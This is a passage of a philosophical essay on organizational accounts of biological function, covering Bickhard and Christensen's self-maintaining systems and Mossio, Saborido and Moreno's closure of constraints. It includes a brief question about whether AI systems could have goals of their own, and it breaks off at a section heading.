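# Intrinsic Norms from Self-Maintenance: Organizational Accounts of Function and the Goals of AI Systems

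## What it means for a norm to belong to the system itself

Organizational accounts of function are a family of views in the philosophy of biology. Their defenders hold that a living thing keeps itself in existence by its own activity, and that this fact determines what its parts ought to do, regardless of what anyone thinks. Philosophers have developed these views since the 1990s, drawing on theoretical biology and the physics of systems that run on a flow of energy. The same ideas now appear in arguments about whether an artificial system could have goals of its own.

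We say that a stopped clock and a heart that pumps too weakly have both gone wrong. The clock fails to meet a standard set by the people who made it and use it to tell the time. If nobody cared about the time, nothing would be wrong with a stopped clock. The source of the heart's standard is harder to identify, because hearts failed, and animals died as a result, long before anyone wanted hearts to pump. Perhaps people still apply the idea of failure to the animal from outside. Or perhaps the standard belongs to the animal itself, but then it is unclear what in the animal sets it, since dissection reveals only physical parts such as muscle and valves.

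A *norm* is a standard by which what a part or system does counts as success or failure. A norm is *derived* when the system has it only because designers, users or owners want something from the system, as with the clock. It is *intrinsic* when the system's own organization determines it, regardless of what anyone outside wants. A part's *function* is what the part is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it happens to do. Hearts are supposed to pump blood, for example, but they also make a thumping sound. A part *malfunctions* when it has a function and fails to perform it. A heart that cannot pump blood is therefore malfunctioning only if it still has the function of pumping. A kidney does not pump blood either, but it isn't malfunctioning, because pumping is not its function.

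An intrinsic norm is still relative to a system, and calling it "intrinsic" is not praise. Bickhard's *Interactive Knowing* gives the example of a parasite's heartbeat, which is functional for the parasite and dysfunctional for its host. Defenders of intrinsic norms deny that these norms are relative to an observer, which is easily confused with being relative to a system.

### Why the part is there, and what it ought to do

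Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, set two demands for any theory of function. The first is teleological, meaning that it concerns explanation by ends. Saying that the heart's function is to pump blood seems to help explain why hearts exist and why they have the structure they have. This is puzzling because pumping is an effect of the heart, and effects do not ordinarily explain their causes. The second demand is normative. The theory must identify which of the things a heart does is the one to judge it by, and must justify that choice by something better than our habit of making it.

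The American philosopher Larry Wright met the teleological demand head on. His article "Functions" appeared in 1973, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits it with having turned the whole debate in a new direction. In Wright's formula, to say that the function of X is Z means that

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z results from X's being there.

Pumping passes both tests, but thumping passes only the second, since the heart produces the sound but is not there because of it. The formula contains a loop that needs explaining, because this morning's heartbeat cannot have built the heart that produced it. A theory of function has to connect what a part does with why the part exists, without making causes run backwards. Selected-effects theorists, the mainstream today, find the connection in the past, when natural selection favoured earlier hearts because they pumped. Organizational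 theorists look for it in the present, in the animal whose heart it is.

Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the demand that a thing's function explain why the thing is there. He argued that we cannot infer the heart's presence from the fact that blood circulates, because an artificial pump would circulate it too; at best we can infer that there is some circulator. Even a valid inference would not be an explanation, just as we can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the building is that high. Cummins allowed one exception, for things that someone put in place for a reason. We can explain why a sundial has an upright pointer by saying that its shadow shows the time, because that is why someone put it there. Suppose instead that the pointer is a stone fragment that fell on a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed,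 and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. Showing the time may well be its function, but that is not why the stone is there. Cummins concluded that hearts and chlorophyll are like the fallen stone, in that no one put them there for a reason.

What a function does explain, on his view, is an ability of the larger system. An assembly line can turn out a product because each worker or machine on it can do some simpler task, and the tasks come in a certain order. Physiologists explain the circulatory system's ability to carry food, oxygen and waste in the same style, and the heart's ability to pump has a place in that explanation. Philosophers call this the causal-role view. Put exactly: relative to an analysis A of a system's capacity to do G, a part has the function of doing F just in case

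- the part is capable of doing F in that system, and
- A gives a proper explanation of the capacity to do G, and does so partly by citing the part's capacity to do F.

This describes a great deal of science well, but its first condition leaves no room for malfunction. A heart too damaged to pump does not meet the condition, so pumping is not its function. Like the kidney, it fails at nothing by not pumping. Cummins was aware of a similar case. In a footnote, he grants that one may properly say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it cannot do so, but only with reference to what its designers or users intended, and he excludes such talk from the science he is describing. He therefore accepts derived norms for artefacts but offers no norm for hearts.

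A causal-role theorist could reply that hearts, as a kind, can pump, and that the damaged one falls short of its kind. But this makes the typical heart the standard, and it is not obvious why an atypical heart should be a worse one. The second condition adds a further difficulty, because doctors can explain in detail how a failing heart floods the lungs with fluid, and relative to that analysis the heart's weakness has a role like any other. Calling one analysis an account of health and the other an account of disease requires a standard from outside both. Cummins did discount trivial analyses, such as one that cites the heart's contribution to a mammal's "circulatory noise". In that case the parts do much the same kind of thing as the whole, and little organization is needed to get from one to the other, so talk of functions has little point. But he admitted that this is a matter of degree,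 and it measures how interesting an explanation is, so it does not rule out the explanation of flooded lungs, which is quite interesting.

Christensen and Bickhard conclude in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* that Cummins's method cannot model normative function by itself, because it supplies no standard for telling successful behaviour from irrelevant or harmful behaviour. Some of Cummins's successors accept this and do not see it as a problem. Mossio and colleagues report that Carl Craver, for example, holds that background assumptions from outside the theory decide which capacity is the right one to analyse. They answer that this fits poorly with how scientists and everyone else ascribe functions. One might reply on Craver's behalf that usage could be confused, so I do not think it can settle the question. A worked-out account of where a standard in the animal could come from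 would count for more.

### A rock, a flame and a cell

The organizational answer starts from a difference in how things last. A rock lasts because its molecules sit in a stable lattice, and removing them would take energy. The processes that formed the rock, such as the cooling of magma, stopped long ago, and it does no work to stay a rock. Christensen and Bickhard point out that a chipped rock does nothing to restore the missing piece, and splitting it produces two smaller rocks that hold together in the same way. A rock would also last if it were sealed in a box, cut off from its surroundings.

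A candle flame is *far from equilibrium*, which means that it persists only while energy or matter flows through it. If the flow stops, as it does when the candle is sealed in a box, the flame goes out and what remains runs down to the same temperature and composition as its surroundings. A chemist can also hold a mixture far from equilibrium by pumping fresh chemicals into a vessel, but there the pumps maintain the conditions, whereas the flame helps to maintain its own. As Bickhard describes it, the flame keeps the temperature above the point at which wax vapour burns. Its heat melts the wax in the candle, so that the wax can climb the wick, and vaporizes the wax in the wick, so that it can burn. The hot air rises, carrying off the waste gases and drawing in fresh oxygen from below. Without these effects, the flame would soon go out. A system whose activity helps to maintain the conditions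 on which its existence depends is a *self-maintaining system*.

Like the flame, a living cell is far from equilibrium and maintains itself, but it also makes its own working parts, whereas the flame did not make its wick or wax. The cell's proteins decay quickly, so it has to keep replacing them, using its DNA as a template. Its membrane keeps the concentrations inside at levels where the chemistry can run, and that chemistry in turn supplies the membrane. The cell also uses energy to get more energy and to repair damage. Unlike the rock, a cell cut in two at an arbitrary place does not usually become two of the same thing. The processes that held it together stop, and only biochemicals remain.

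A self-maintaining system has to behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist. Mossio and colleagues take the conditions under which it can exist to be the norms of what it does, so that "the activity of the system becomes its own norm". These norms don't depend on what anyone outside the system wants. On their view, even the flame has a norm in this thin sense, but they ascribe no functions to its components, because these all contribute to a single effect and their contributions can't be told apart. An animal is different, because it has grown a heart, lungs and kidneys that keep it going in different ways. The later arguments all depend on whether this step from conditions of existence to norms is sound.

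The heart now fits Wright's formula without any reference to ancestors. Its pumping keeps the animal alive, and the living animal feeds and repairs the heart. If the heart stops pumping, the animal dies and the heart decays. Organizational theorists can therefore also answer Cummins, who called what the heart does causally irrelevant to its presence. He was asking what put the heart there in the first place. That is more or less the only question to ask about a rock, which stays once it is there. But anything far from equilibrium also has to be maintained, and the heart's pumping helps maintain the heart. A heart that pumps weakly can also be failing by a standard, because the animal's need doesn't shrink when the heart does less. It is still open whether such a need is really a norm or only a condition that we describe in normative words, and many readers will feel that a flame that is going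 out has not failed at anything.

### Kant, Jonas and autopoiesis

Immanuel Kant described the idea in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), before it was put in thermodynamic terms, by comparing a watch with a tree. In both, each part is there for the sake of the others. But a wheel in a watch only moves other wheels and doesn't produce them, and a watch can't replace lost parts or repair itself. A tree produces and repairs its own parts, and its leaves feed the trunk that bears them. Kant called things like the tree natural ends and said that a natural end is both cause and effect of itself. He attributed the difference to a "formative power" that the tree has in addition to the power to move.

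Kant wrote in the *Critique of Judgment* that it is absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain how even a blade of grass comes about from natural laws that no intention had ordered. But he thought it just as presumptuous to declare that nature could have no hidden mechanism capable of producing organisms, so he allowed no objective judgement on whether there are intentions behind them. Today's organizational theorists have kept his description of the organism without his caution. They take it to be a plain fact about the organism that its parts produce one another, and they think its norms follow from that fact.

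Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, added an emphasis on risk. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he observed that an organism keeps its form only by constantly exchanging its matter. Unlike a stone, it must keep acting to continue existing, and it may fail. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism has a concern for its own continuation. This is much more than the organizational step requires, and Bickhard, for one, says explicitly that his argument does not need the system to take an interest in its own existence.

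The most direct ancestor is *autopoiesis*, or self-production, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. The central essay in their *Autopoiesis and Cognition* describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components interact to continually regenerate the network that produced them, and they mark it off as a distinct unit in space. A cell is the standard example. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis implies intrinsic instability, which would make autopoietic systems more like a flame than a rock.

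Organizational accounts descend from the work of Maturana and Varela, who denied that organisms have purposes of their own. One chapter of their essay is titled "Dispensability of Teleonomy" (teleonomy being apparent purposefulness), and the cybernetician Stafford Beer, in his preface, welcomed the "destruction of teleology". Maturana had explained the reason in an earlier essay with a story about two groups of builders. The first group has a plan of a house and knows that it is building one. In the second group, each worker has a copy of the same book, which describes no house and only gives directions for what to do as one's relations to the surroundings change. Both groups end up building a house, but in the second case only an observer calls it that. Maturana thought that genes and nervous systems work like the second group's books. From the fact that organisms produce themselves, he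 and Varela inferred that an organism's purposes exist only in an observer's description. Organizational theorists start from nearly the same fact and infer that organisms are the only things whose purposes don't depend on an observer. The description of the organism is compatible with both conclusions, so the later accounts need a further argument to get from self-production to purpose, and they offer different ones.

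### The thesis, and a question about designers

The thesis is that a system has norms of its own if and only if its own activity helps keep it in existence. This combines two claims, and one can accept one without the other. The first is that self-maintenance is sufficient for having such norms, so an animal with a weak heart is doing badly by a standard that nobody imposed on it. The second, more sweeping claim is that self-maintenance is necessary. Every other standard by which we judge things, from clocks to computer programs, is then a derived norm, which would lapse if the people concerned stopped caring.

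The "only when" condition matters for AI systems. Designers give such a system a goal by writing it down as an objective or by training the system until it behaves accordingly, and the system may then pursue that goal with great persistence and skill. Yet a chess program that loses every game continues to exist exactly as before, and only its makers are disappointed. Mossio and colleagues expected their account to extend to artefacts but left the matter for later work. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) asks whether adaptive behaviour and programmed autonomy in current AI are enough for organizational closure, in which a system produces the conditions of its own existence, or whether closure requires something more that present artificial systems lack.

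A goal's outside origin may not settle whether it belongs to the system. Breeders decided how much milk a dairy cow should give, but whether her heart is working properly still depends on what the cow needs. What would have to be true of an AI system for a goal its designers gave it to become a standard by which the system itself could fail?

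## Bickhard and Christensen: norms from systems that must work to persist

The philosophers Mark Bickhard and Wayne Christensen hold that a system has norms of its own if it must keep working to exist and its own activity does some of that work. Bickhard introduced his theory of self-maintaining systems in 1993, and Christensen independently developed a similar theory of systems he called *autonomous*. The two combined their ideas in a 2002 paper in the philosophy journal *The Monist*. They wanted to derive norms from physics without assuming a designer or a history of natural selection.

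### An asymmetry in physics

Success is better than failure, so a theory that derives norms from physics has to find a similar asymmetry in physics. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, remarks that physics draws many distinctions but that few of them are asymmetric. He thinks thermodynamics offers one. An atom, like the rock in its sealed box, lasts without any work. It sits in an *energy well*, meaning that it keeps its organization unless something strikes it with enough energy to disrupt it. Anything far from equilibrium lasts only while something does work to maintain it.

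In *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, Christensen and Bickhard derive the difference between function and dysfunction from this asymmetry. Some processes help maintain a far-from-equilibrium system, while others make no difference or do harm. A process that helps *serves a function* for that system and is useful to it in that sense. If it helps too little, the system ends, which changes what happens next in the world. This matters to them because they think a norm should make a causal difference, and they deny that norms can do so on selected-effects accounts.

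The definition so far leaves open where the help comes from, and Bickhard's 2016 paper allows it to come from outside. The pumps that keep a chemist's mixture far from equilibrium would then serve a function for the mixture, which seems too broad if the norms are to belong to the system. Vehkavaara (2003), in *Natural self-interest, interactive representation, and the emergence of objects and Umwelt*, builds on Bickhard's work but requires the system to contribute to its own maintenance. If others do all the maintaining, nothing the system does affects whether it lasts, and it has no "natural self-interest". Vehkavaara holds that a system need not represent its interests at all, so the phrase doesn't imply awareness. Similarly, Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, write that a system which contributes to its own maintenance has a "normative stake" in its existence, and they include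 the candle flame.

Christensen and Bickhard define an autonomous system as one that is *cohesive*, meaning that it interacts with its surroundings as a causally integrated whole, and that does work to produce at least some of the conditions for its cohesion. They contrast a cell with the howl of a public-address system. The microphone picks up the howl from the loudspeaker and feeds it back in, so the howl helps to keep itself going, but the amplifier does almost all the work. A cell has its own machinery for turning energy into forms it can use and for responding to disturbances. They don't specify how much of the work a system has to do for itself. It can't be all of it, because animals depend on food and oxygen that they did not make. Bickhard treats autonomy as a matter of degree.

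### Three processes that need one another

To show how functions fit together, Christensen and Bickhard describe a simple autonomous system of three processes, A, B and C. Each depends on the other two and can run only while they stay within certain ranges. The surroundings must also stay within certain ranges.

Their biological example also has three processes, so let A be the activity of the heart, B the metabolism of the cells, and C movement, which includes breathing, eating and excreting. They give no figures, so the ones in this table are invented, on a scale where 100 is the normal level of each process.

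| Process | Level of A it needs | Level of B it needs | Level of C it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: heart activity | – | 60 to 140 | 50 to 150 |
| B: cell metabolism | 50 to 200 | – | 50 to 150 |
| C: movement | 40 to 200 | 70 to 130 | – |

If the heart weakens to 80, every requirement is still met and the animal carries on. If it weakens to 45, movement continues because it needs only 40, but metabolism needs 50 and begins to fall. Once metabolism drops below 70, the muscles that draw breath and gather food fail. Once it drops below 60, the heart muscle can't keep beating either. The heart was only five points short of what metabolism needed, but the resulting fall in metabolism stops the heart and everything that depends on it.

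On this model, a dysfunction is basically a process requirement that goes unmet. When a heart stops, the basic dysfunction is that cells no longer get the nutrient and waste transport their metabolism requires. Christensen and Bickhard admit that this approach is "highly unusual", since most theories start from a part that fails to do its job. It suits cases in which no part has broken. Blood flow in the legs depends partly on leg movement, so passengers who sit still through a long flight can develop clots even though their hearts and calf muscles are healthy. On this account, pumping blood is a function of the calf muscles whenever their movement helps the blood along, though philosophers may hesitate to call it one. The muscles can serve other functions too, such as walking.

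The approach does less well with a patient whose heart has failed and who lives on an artificial pump. The pump meets the cells' requirement, so the basic dysfunction is gone, but we would still want to say that something is wrong with the heart. To say that, we need an account of what it is for a part to *have* a function even while it isn't serving it. Christensen and Bickhard leave this open in the joint paper for lack of space, but they expect the history of selection and other factors to play some role in the answer.

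Their model does explain why some failures are worse than others. We can add eyesight to the example as a fourth process, D, which needs the heart and metabolism. Only movement directly needs eyesight, because the animal has to find its food, and we can assume it needs D to be at least 30. Mild short-sightedness lowers D to 70, which still meets every requirement. When fruit is hard to find, movement might need D to be at least 80. The animal then eats less and C slips to 75, which the heart and metabolism can tolerate, so the animal gets thinner but survives. Heart failure is worse because every other process depends on the heart, directly or indirectly.

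The ranking can change with circumstances. Christensen and Bickhard consider a short-sighted monkey or ape that lives in a group. It may forage badly and misread others' intentions, and so lose health and status. But plentiful food or powerful allies may soften these losses, and it may learn to rely on its hearing and to watch its companions for signs of a predator. If it can't compensate and fails to notice a predator, mild short-sightedness kills it.

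The heart at 80 meets every requirement, so by the basic definition the animal has no dysfunction, but a vet might well disagree. Christensen and Bickhard answer with an idea from the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who described a species' niche as a region in an abstract space whose dimensions are environmental factors, such as temperature. The region contains all the combinations of these factors in which the species can persist. Christensen and Bickhard apply the idea to single organisms as well and suggest that a mild dysfunction shrinks the range of circumstances in which an animal could survive. A heart at 80 is good enough for an animal at rest, but perhaps not for a long chase.

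This lets dysfunction come in degrees, but it also requires a baseline. If an animal's heart has weakened, we can compare its present range with its earlier one. But an animal born with the same weak heart never had a wider range, so to call it unhealthy we would have to compare it with others of its kind, which is the same appeal to the typical heart that caused trouble for causal-role theorists.

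### What switching adds

A candle flame can keep itself going only by burning, so it has no alternative if the wax runs out. Bickhard contrasts it with a bacterium, an example he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. The bacterium keeps swimming while it is moving towards higher concentrations of sugar. If it is moving towards lower concentrations, it stops and tumbles, which turns it in a new direction, and then it swims again. Bickhard calls this *recursive self-maintenance*. The bacterium maintains its own condition of being self-maintaining by switching between activities as conditions change.

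The immediate gain is that the system can last in a wider range of conditions, as Bickhard points out in *Function, Anticipation, Representation*. Let S be the set of conditions in which continuing to swim helps the bacterium, and T the set in which tumbling helps. If it could only swim, it could maintain itself only in S. Since it can do both, and can detect which is called for, it can maintain itself in any condition in S or T.

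Bickhard, in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, sets out what this takes. The system needs

- some way of telling conditions apart,
- at least two activities that contribute to its persistence in different conditions, and
- a connection that switches between the activities according to what it detects.

All of this depends on structures that change slowly enough to count as fixed while the bacterium swims and tumbles. The bacterium must maintain these structures too, and Bickhard identifies this maintenance with metabolism. He also describes an intermediate case, a cell that does nothing but "burn" sulphur. Unlike the flame, this cell has complex machinery for directing energy, but it doesn't switch between activities.

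A thermostat also uses durable parts to detect a condition and switch between two activities. But it would last just as well in a cold room, so its switching does not maintain it. It is therefore not recursively self-maintaining by Bickhard's definition, however reliably it switches. If we say that it should have turned the heating on, we are applying our own norm.

A system that depends on switching between activities can fail in a new way, by carrying out the wrong activity for the conditions. A flame without wax fails because it can no longer burn, but a bacterium can fail even while swimming perfectly well, if it ought to be tumbling instead.

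### Presupposition and error

An activity that helps maintain a system does so only under certain conditions, which Bickhard calls the activity's *dynamic presuppositions*. The flame's burning presupposes that wax remains and that nothing draws off heat faster than the flame can replace it. Presupposing something in this sense only means depending on it, since nothing in the flame represents the wax. The bacterium's swimming presupposes, among other things, that there is more food where its surroundings are sweeter.

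Suppose someone adds to the water a sweet substance that triggers the bacterium's sugar detectors but gives the bacterium no energy. The bacterium swims towards the source and tumbles whenever it heads away, just as it would with sugar. Its detectors and swimming machinery work properly, but it is starving. Continuing to swim towards the source is a mistake by a standard that comes from the bacterium's own need for food.

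Bickhard (2009) sees the beginnings of representation here. In *The interactivist model*, he argues that when a system starts an activity, it implicitly assumes that its surroundings are of a kind in which the activity will succeed. That assumption can be true or false, and in the sweetened water it is false. The dynamic presuppositions are the content of the representation, since they determine what must hold for it to be true.

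The example also shows why Bickhard objects to a more familiar view, on which an inner state represents whatever it corresponds to, such as its cause. Sugar and the sweet substance both cause the same state in the bacterium, so on this view the state could just as well represent "sugar or the sweet substance", and it would never be wrong. Bickhard argues that a correspondence either exists or doesn't, but a theory of representation needs three possibilities: correct representation, incorrect representation, and no representation. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor have tried to add a condition that separates correct cases from incorrect ones, but Bickhard rejects these repairs. His own theory separates them by what the activity needs in order to help the system.

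A system can be in error without being able to detect it, but Bickhard insists on error that the system can detect, because it can use only that kind to guide its behaviour or to learn. His usual example is a frog that could flick its tongue at a fly on one side or at a worm on the other. Detecting a single condition can't settle what the frog does, so it needs an internal indication of which actions are currently available. It only has to be set up for a situation in which flicking its tongue in a certain direction leads to eating, and doesn't have to represent the fly as a fly. If it flicks and catches nothing, the outcome differs from what it was set up for, and the frog can use that difference. Allen and Bickhard therefore distinguish the success or failure of the action, which the frog gets as feedback, from the truth or falsity of what the action presupposed about the surroundings.

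In the sweetened water, the bacterium's swimming meets one of these standards but not the other. Its surroundings get sweeter as it swims, so it has no sign that its presupposition of food ahead is false. If low energy also changed its behaviour, the bacterium could register that something had gone wrong, but perhaps not what. Bickhard's theory connects the standards by treating an animal's expectations as part of how it keeps itself alive, which is plausible for a frog that lives among real flies. But the standards are still different, because an action can go just as the system is set up to expect and still do nothing to keep the system in existence. Only the dependence on food makes the norm intrinsic in the sense that Bickhard wants.

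Bickhard extends the theory to the representation of objects. A child's toy block offers many possible views and ways of handling it, and the child can get from any of them to any other, for instance by turning the block round. If the block is put away in a toy box, these possibilities remain available through a few extra steps, but if it is burned, they are lost. In his view, representing the block consists in having this stable web of possible interactions. The web is far more complicated than the bacterium's switching, but its norms are supposed to have the same source.

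Robert Cummins describes a toy car that steers by a peg running along a groove in a card, where the shape of the groove matches the turns of a maze. For Cummins, the card represents the maze because their structures match. Bickhard replies that the card is correct only if we assume the car is supposed to get through the maze, and that assumption comes from the observer. If we wanted the car to hit a particular wall, the same card would be wrong. He says the same of a word-processing program's function, which comes from its users or designers. This report calls these derived norms.

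### What a part is supposed to do

Bickhard also uses presupposition to fill the gap that the joint paper left. The other organs can serve their functions only if the kidney filters the blood. He concludes that the kidney *has* the function of filtering blood because the rest of the system presupposes that it will. A damaged kidney still has this function because the other organs still need clean blood, so it is malfunctioning. The theory therefore treats serving a function as more basic than having one, which depends on what other processes need in order to serve their own functions.

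This explains malfunction without reference to the kidney's ancestors. It is less clear how the presupposition attaches to a particular part. In one formulation, Bickhard writes that the organs presuppose that something at the kidney's location will filter blood. But if a surgeon removes a kidney and fatty tissue fills the space, nobody would call the fat a malfunctioning filter. He also writes of a presupposed part, which avoids this result. But we then need a way to recognize a part as a kidney when it no longer filters anything, and the obvious guide would be its history or its resemblance to other kidneys. So Christensen and Bickhard may have been right to leave room for selection in this part of the theory.

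### The charge of circularity

Christensen and Bickhard also consider the objection that they assume the norms they are trying to explain. They explain norms in terms of autonomy, since a process serves a function if it contributes to an autonomous system. But they describe autonomy as a system generating itself, which sounds like something a system could do well or badly, so autonomy may already be a normative idea.

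Earlier theories had run into this difficulty. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, pioneers of cybernetics, the study of control systems, proposed to explain purposive behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system corrects its departures from a goal. Critics objected that this leaves goals unexplained, since the theory explains goal-directed behaviour by feedback mechanisms and then explains those mechanisms as ones that regulate for a goal. Theories that define a function as a contribution to health have a similar problem, because health is itself a normative idea.

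In reply, Christensen and Bickhard divide autonomy into two physical conditions. The system must contain processes that perform work, and it must be cohesive as a whole. Either condition can occur without the other. A rock is cohesive, but it has no processes that work to keep it so. Many processes do work without holding themselves together, and a landslide might be an example. We can therefore identify work and cohesion separately, without presupposing a norm. In an autonomous system the work sustains the cohesion, so we can take the cohesion as our reference point and ask whether each process contributes to it.

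This seems enough to show that the definition isn't circular, but it doesn't explain why cohesion should be the reference point. An animal's metabolism also warms the air around it, and we could instead ask how much each process contributes to that warming. Christensen and Bickhard can answer with the asymmetry they began with. If the animal loses its cohesion, all its other processes stop, including those that warm the air, but the animal doesn't depend on having warmed the air. This is a good reason to single out cohesion when we explain how the animal lasts, but we would need a further reason to call lasting a success.

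The reply also requires a clear idea of which systems are cohesive, and Christensen and Bickhard apply the term widely. They count species and cities as autonomous, along with cells and animals. A species generates itself, they argue, and reproduction is the process that makes it cohesive. On this view, spawning serves a function for Pacific salmon as a species but is disastrous for the individual fish, which die soon afterward. Christensen and Bickhard can accept both claims because they define functions relative to a system. It is harder to see how a species could interact with its surroundings as an integrated whole when some of its populations live on different continents and never meet.

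Bickhard added to the difficulty in 2016 with the example of a field of crabgrass that spreads by runners, some alive, some decaying and some already decayed. He asked what the unit or units in such a field are, and whether there is any fact of the matter. He thinks living processes sometimes form distinct units and sometimes don't. If a runner drains one patch of grass to feed another, it helps the field as a whole but harms the drained patch, so we can't say whether it serves a function until we specify which system we mean.

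## Mossio, Saborido and Moreno: norms from constraints that maintain one another

On Bickhard's theory, anything that helps keep a far-from-equilibrium system going serves a function for it, even if the system did nothing to produce it. For Mossio and colleagues, a part has a function only if it helps maintain the system and the system also produces and maintains the part. An animal's heart meets both conditions. Oxygen also helps maintain the animal, but it has no function because the animal doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues regard their central idea as the same as Christensen and Bickhard's, but they think the earlier work was not precise enough about what a function is, and that this may be why philosophers paid it so little attention.

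Mossio, Saborido and Moreno's 2009 paper was rather loose about what it takes for a system and its parts to maintain one another. In 2015, Mossio and Maël Montévil published more exact definitions, which make the 2009 account of function easier to test.

### Constraints and processes

Seas evaporate into clouds, clouds fall as rain, and rain feeds the rivers that refill the seas. Each stage keeps the next one going, so the water cycle seems to maintain itself, yet hardly anyone would say that a cloud can malfunction. Mossio, Montévil and Longo (2016), in *Theoretical principles for biology*, think the theory of autopoiesis has trouble excluding such cases, because it doesn't specify which things in a living system have to depend on one another. Their answer is *constraints*, structures that channel a process and come out of it unchanged. Let A→B be a process in which A becomes B. Then C is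 a constraint on that process at timescale τ if and only if

- at τ, the process runs differently under the influence of C than it does without C, and
- at τ, the aspects of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. They bring it close to every cell, whereas without them it could only diffuse, and their layout doesn't change in the time oxygen takes to get from the lungs to the tissues. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly when it binds to the molecules it works on, but returns to its original state by the end of the reaction. Over much longer periods, enzymes decay and the body grows new vessels. So something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and timescale. Crystallins, for example, are proteins that make the lens of the eye transparent, but in other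 organs they act as enzymes.

A cloud fails the test because it turns into the rain it produces, which makes it an input to the process, like the wax in a candle. A riverbed comes closer because it channels the river, hardly changes while a given stretch of water flows past, and has been carved by the river over centuries. But this loop has only one constraint, and closure requires at least two.

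### Dependence and closure

An organism's own processes repair or replace its constraints as they wear out, whereas a ball rolling down a slope does nothing to maintain the slope. A constraint C, acting at timescale τ, *depends on* another constraint D if D channels a process that produces C at another timescale, τ′. For example, an enzyme depends on the ribosomes that assemble it and the messenger RNA they follow, which count as constraints because making the enzyme does not use them up.

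A set of constraints is *closed* if and only if, for every constraint in the set,

- it depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set, and
- at least one other constraint in the set depends directly on it.

Mossio and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract diagram of five constraints, three of which form a closed set. We can make five such constraints concrete by imagining a very simple cell that lives in a crevice in a rock.

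| Constraint | What it does | Depends on | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crevice | holds warm water in place, so that the parts of new assemblers can join | none of the others | assembler |
| Assembler | puts together new enzymes | crevice, membrane | enzyme |
| Enzyme | attaches fresh fat molecules to the membrane | assembler | membrane |
| Membrane | keeps the parts of new assemblers close together, and shapes the crust as it forms | enzyme | assembler, crust |
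| Crust | deflects grit that would do the cell no harm | membrane | none of the others |

The assembler, the enzyme and the membrane pass both tests and form a closed set. The crevice supports the assembler but depends on nothing in the cell, and the crust depends on the membrane but supports nothing.

If we remove the enzyme, the membrane holds at first, but it loses fat molecules that nothing now replaces and begins to leak. The parts of new assemblers then drift off before they can join, and once the old assemblers have decayed, the cell cannot make another enzyme. Removing the crust does not affect the cell. Removing the crevice also destroys the cell, even though the crevice is not in the closed set. A constraint can be indispensable to a closed set without belonging to it, because membership also requires that the set maintain the constraint.

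The word "directly" in the definition excludes very long chains of dependence, which would otherwise link almost everything to almost everything else. Mossio and colleagues explain it in terms of time, requiring that none of the processes that maintain C come after the process that D channels. Their biological illustration may not meet this condition. They say that the small intestine and the blood vessels depend on each other, since the intestine lets nutrients into the blood and the vessels carry them to the cells of both. But the cells of the vessels can use a nutrient only after the intestine has absorbed it, so the intestine's contribution to the vessels looks indirect. They offer the illustration as a simplification, so this problem may not matter much.

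As stated, the definition also counts all the constraints in two cats on different continents as a single closed set, since each constraint depends on another in the combined set and supports another. We can easily fix this by requiring a chain of dependence from every constraint in the set to every other. An animal would still contain many smaller closed sets, which Mossio and colleagues accept because they hold that each of its cells has its own closure.

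On this view, DNA is one constraint among others, and the organism's norms aren't instructions written in it. Outside a cell, DNA does nothing and decays, with an estimated half-life of 521 years. Its structure has lasted much longer in living lineages because cells keep copying and repairing it.

### Functional, useful and dysfunctional

In 2009 Mossio and colleagues defined function by three conditions. A trait T has a function in a self-maintaining system S if and only if

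- **C1:** T contributes to maintaining the organization of S,
- **C2:** constraints that belong to this organization produce and maintain T, and
- **C3:** S is organizationally differentiated.

A system is *organizationally differentiated* if it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. Having many kinds of ingredients is not enough, which is why the molecules in a flame have no functions. Mossio and colleagues give a chemical example. If a mixture contains one kind of catalyst that only produces copies of itself, the mixture contributes to its own maintenance in only one way, and its parts have no functions. If some of the catalysts start producing a different molecule, which forms a membrane around the mixture and keeps the raw materials concentrated, then catalyst and membrane contribute in different ways, and both have functions.

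The three conditions sort a working heart, oxygen and a defective heart as follows.

| | Helps maintain the organization (C1) | The organization produces and maintains it (C2) | The system is differentiated (C3) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working heart | yes | yes | yes | functional |
| Oxygen | yes | no | yes | useful |
| Heart that cannot pump adequately | no | yes | yes | dysfunctional |

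Mossio and colleagues also count food and gravity as useful. We can say what oxygen is for in an animal, but its usefulness to the animal doesn't explain why there is any oxygen. Oxygen and food don't qualify under the later definition of a constraint, because the body uses them up, so they could not belong to a closed set of constraints. Gravity does constrain how an animal develops, but no animal helps to maintain it, so it is like the crevice.

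In a footnote, Mossio and colleagues suggest that C2 might also separate organs from artefacts. A hammer needs people to make it but not to keep it in existence, whereas a heart needs the animal for both.

The table alone doesn't explain why the defective heart counts as dysfunctional. A trait has a function if and only if it meets all three conditions. This heart doesn't, so it seems to have no function to fail at, which was also the problem with Cummins's view. The heart's thumping gets the same results in the table (no, yes and yes), yet nobody thinks the noise is a dysfunction. Mossio and colleagues deal with both problems by defining functions for types of trait within a class of systems. In systems organized as human beings are, hearts pump blood and so help maintain the organization. The defective heart is of that type and fails to do this, while the thumping doesn't stop a heart from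 pumping.

### Regimes of self-maintenance

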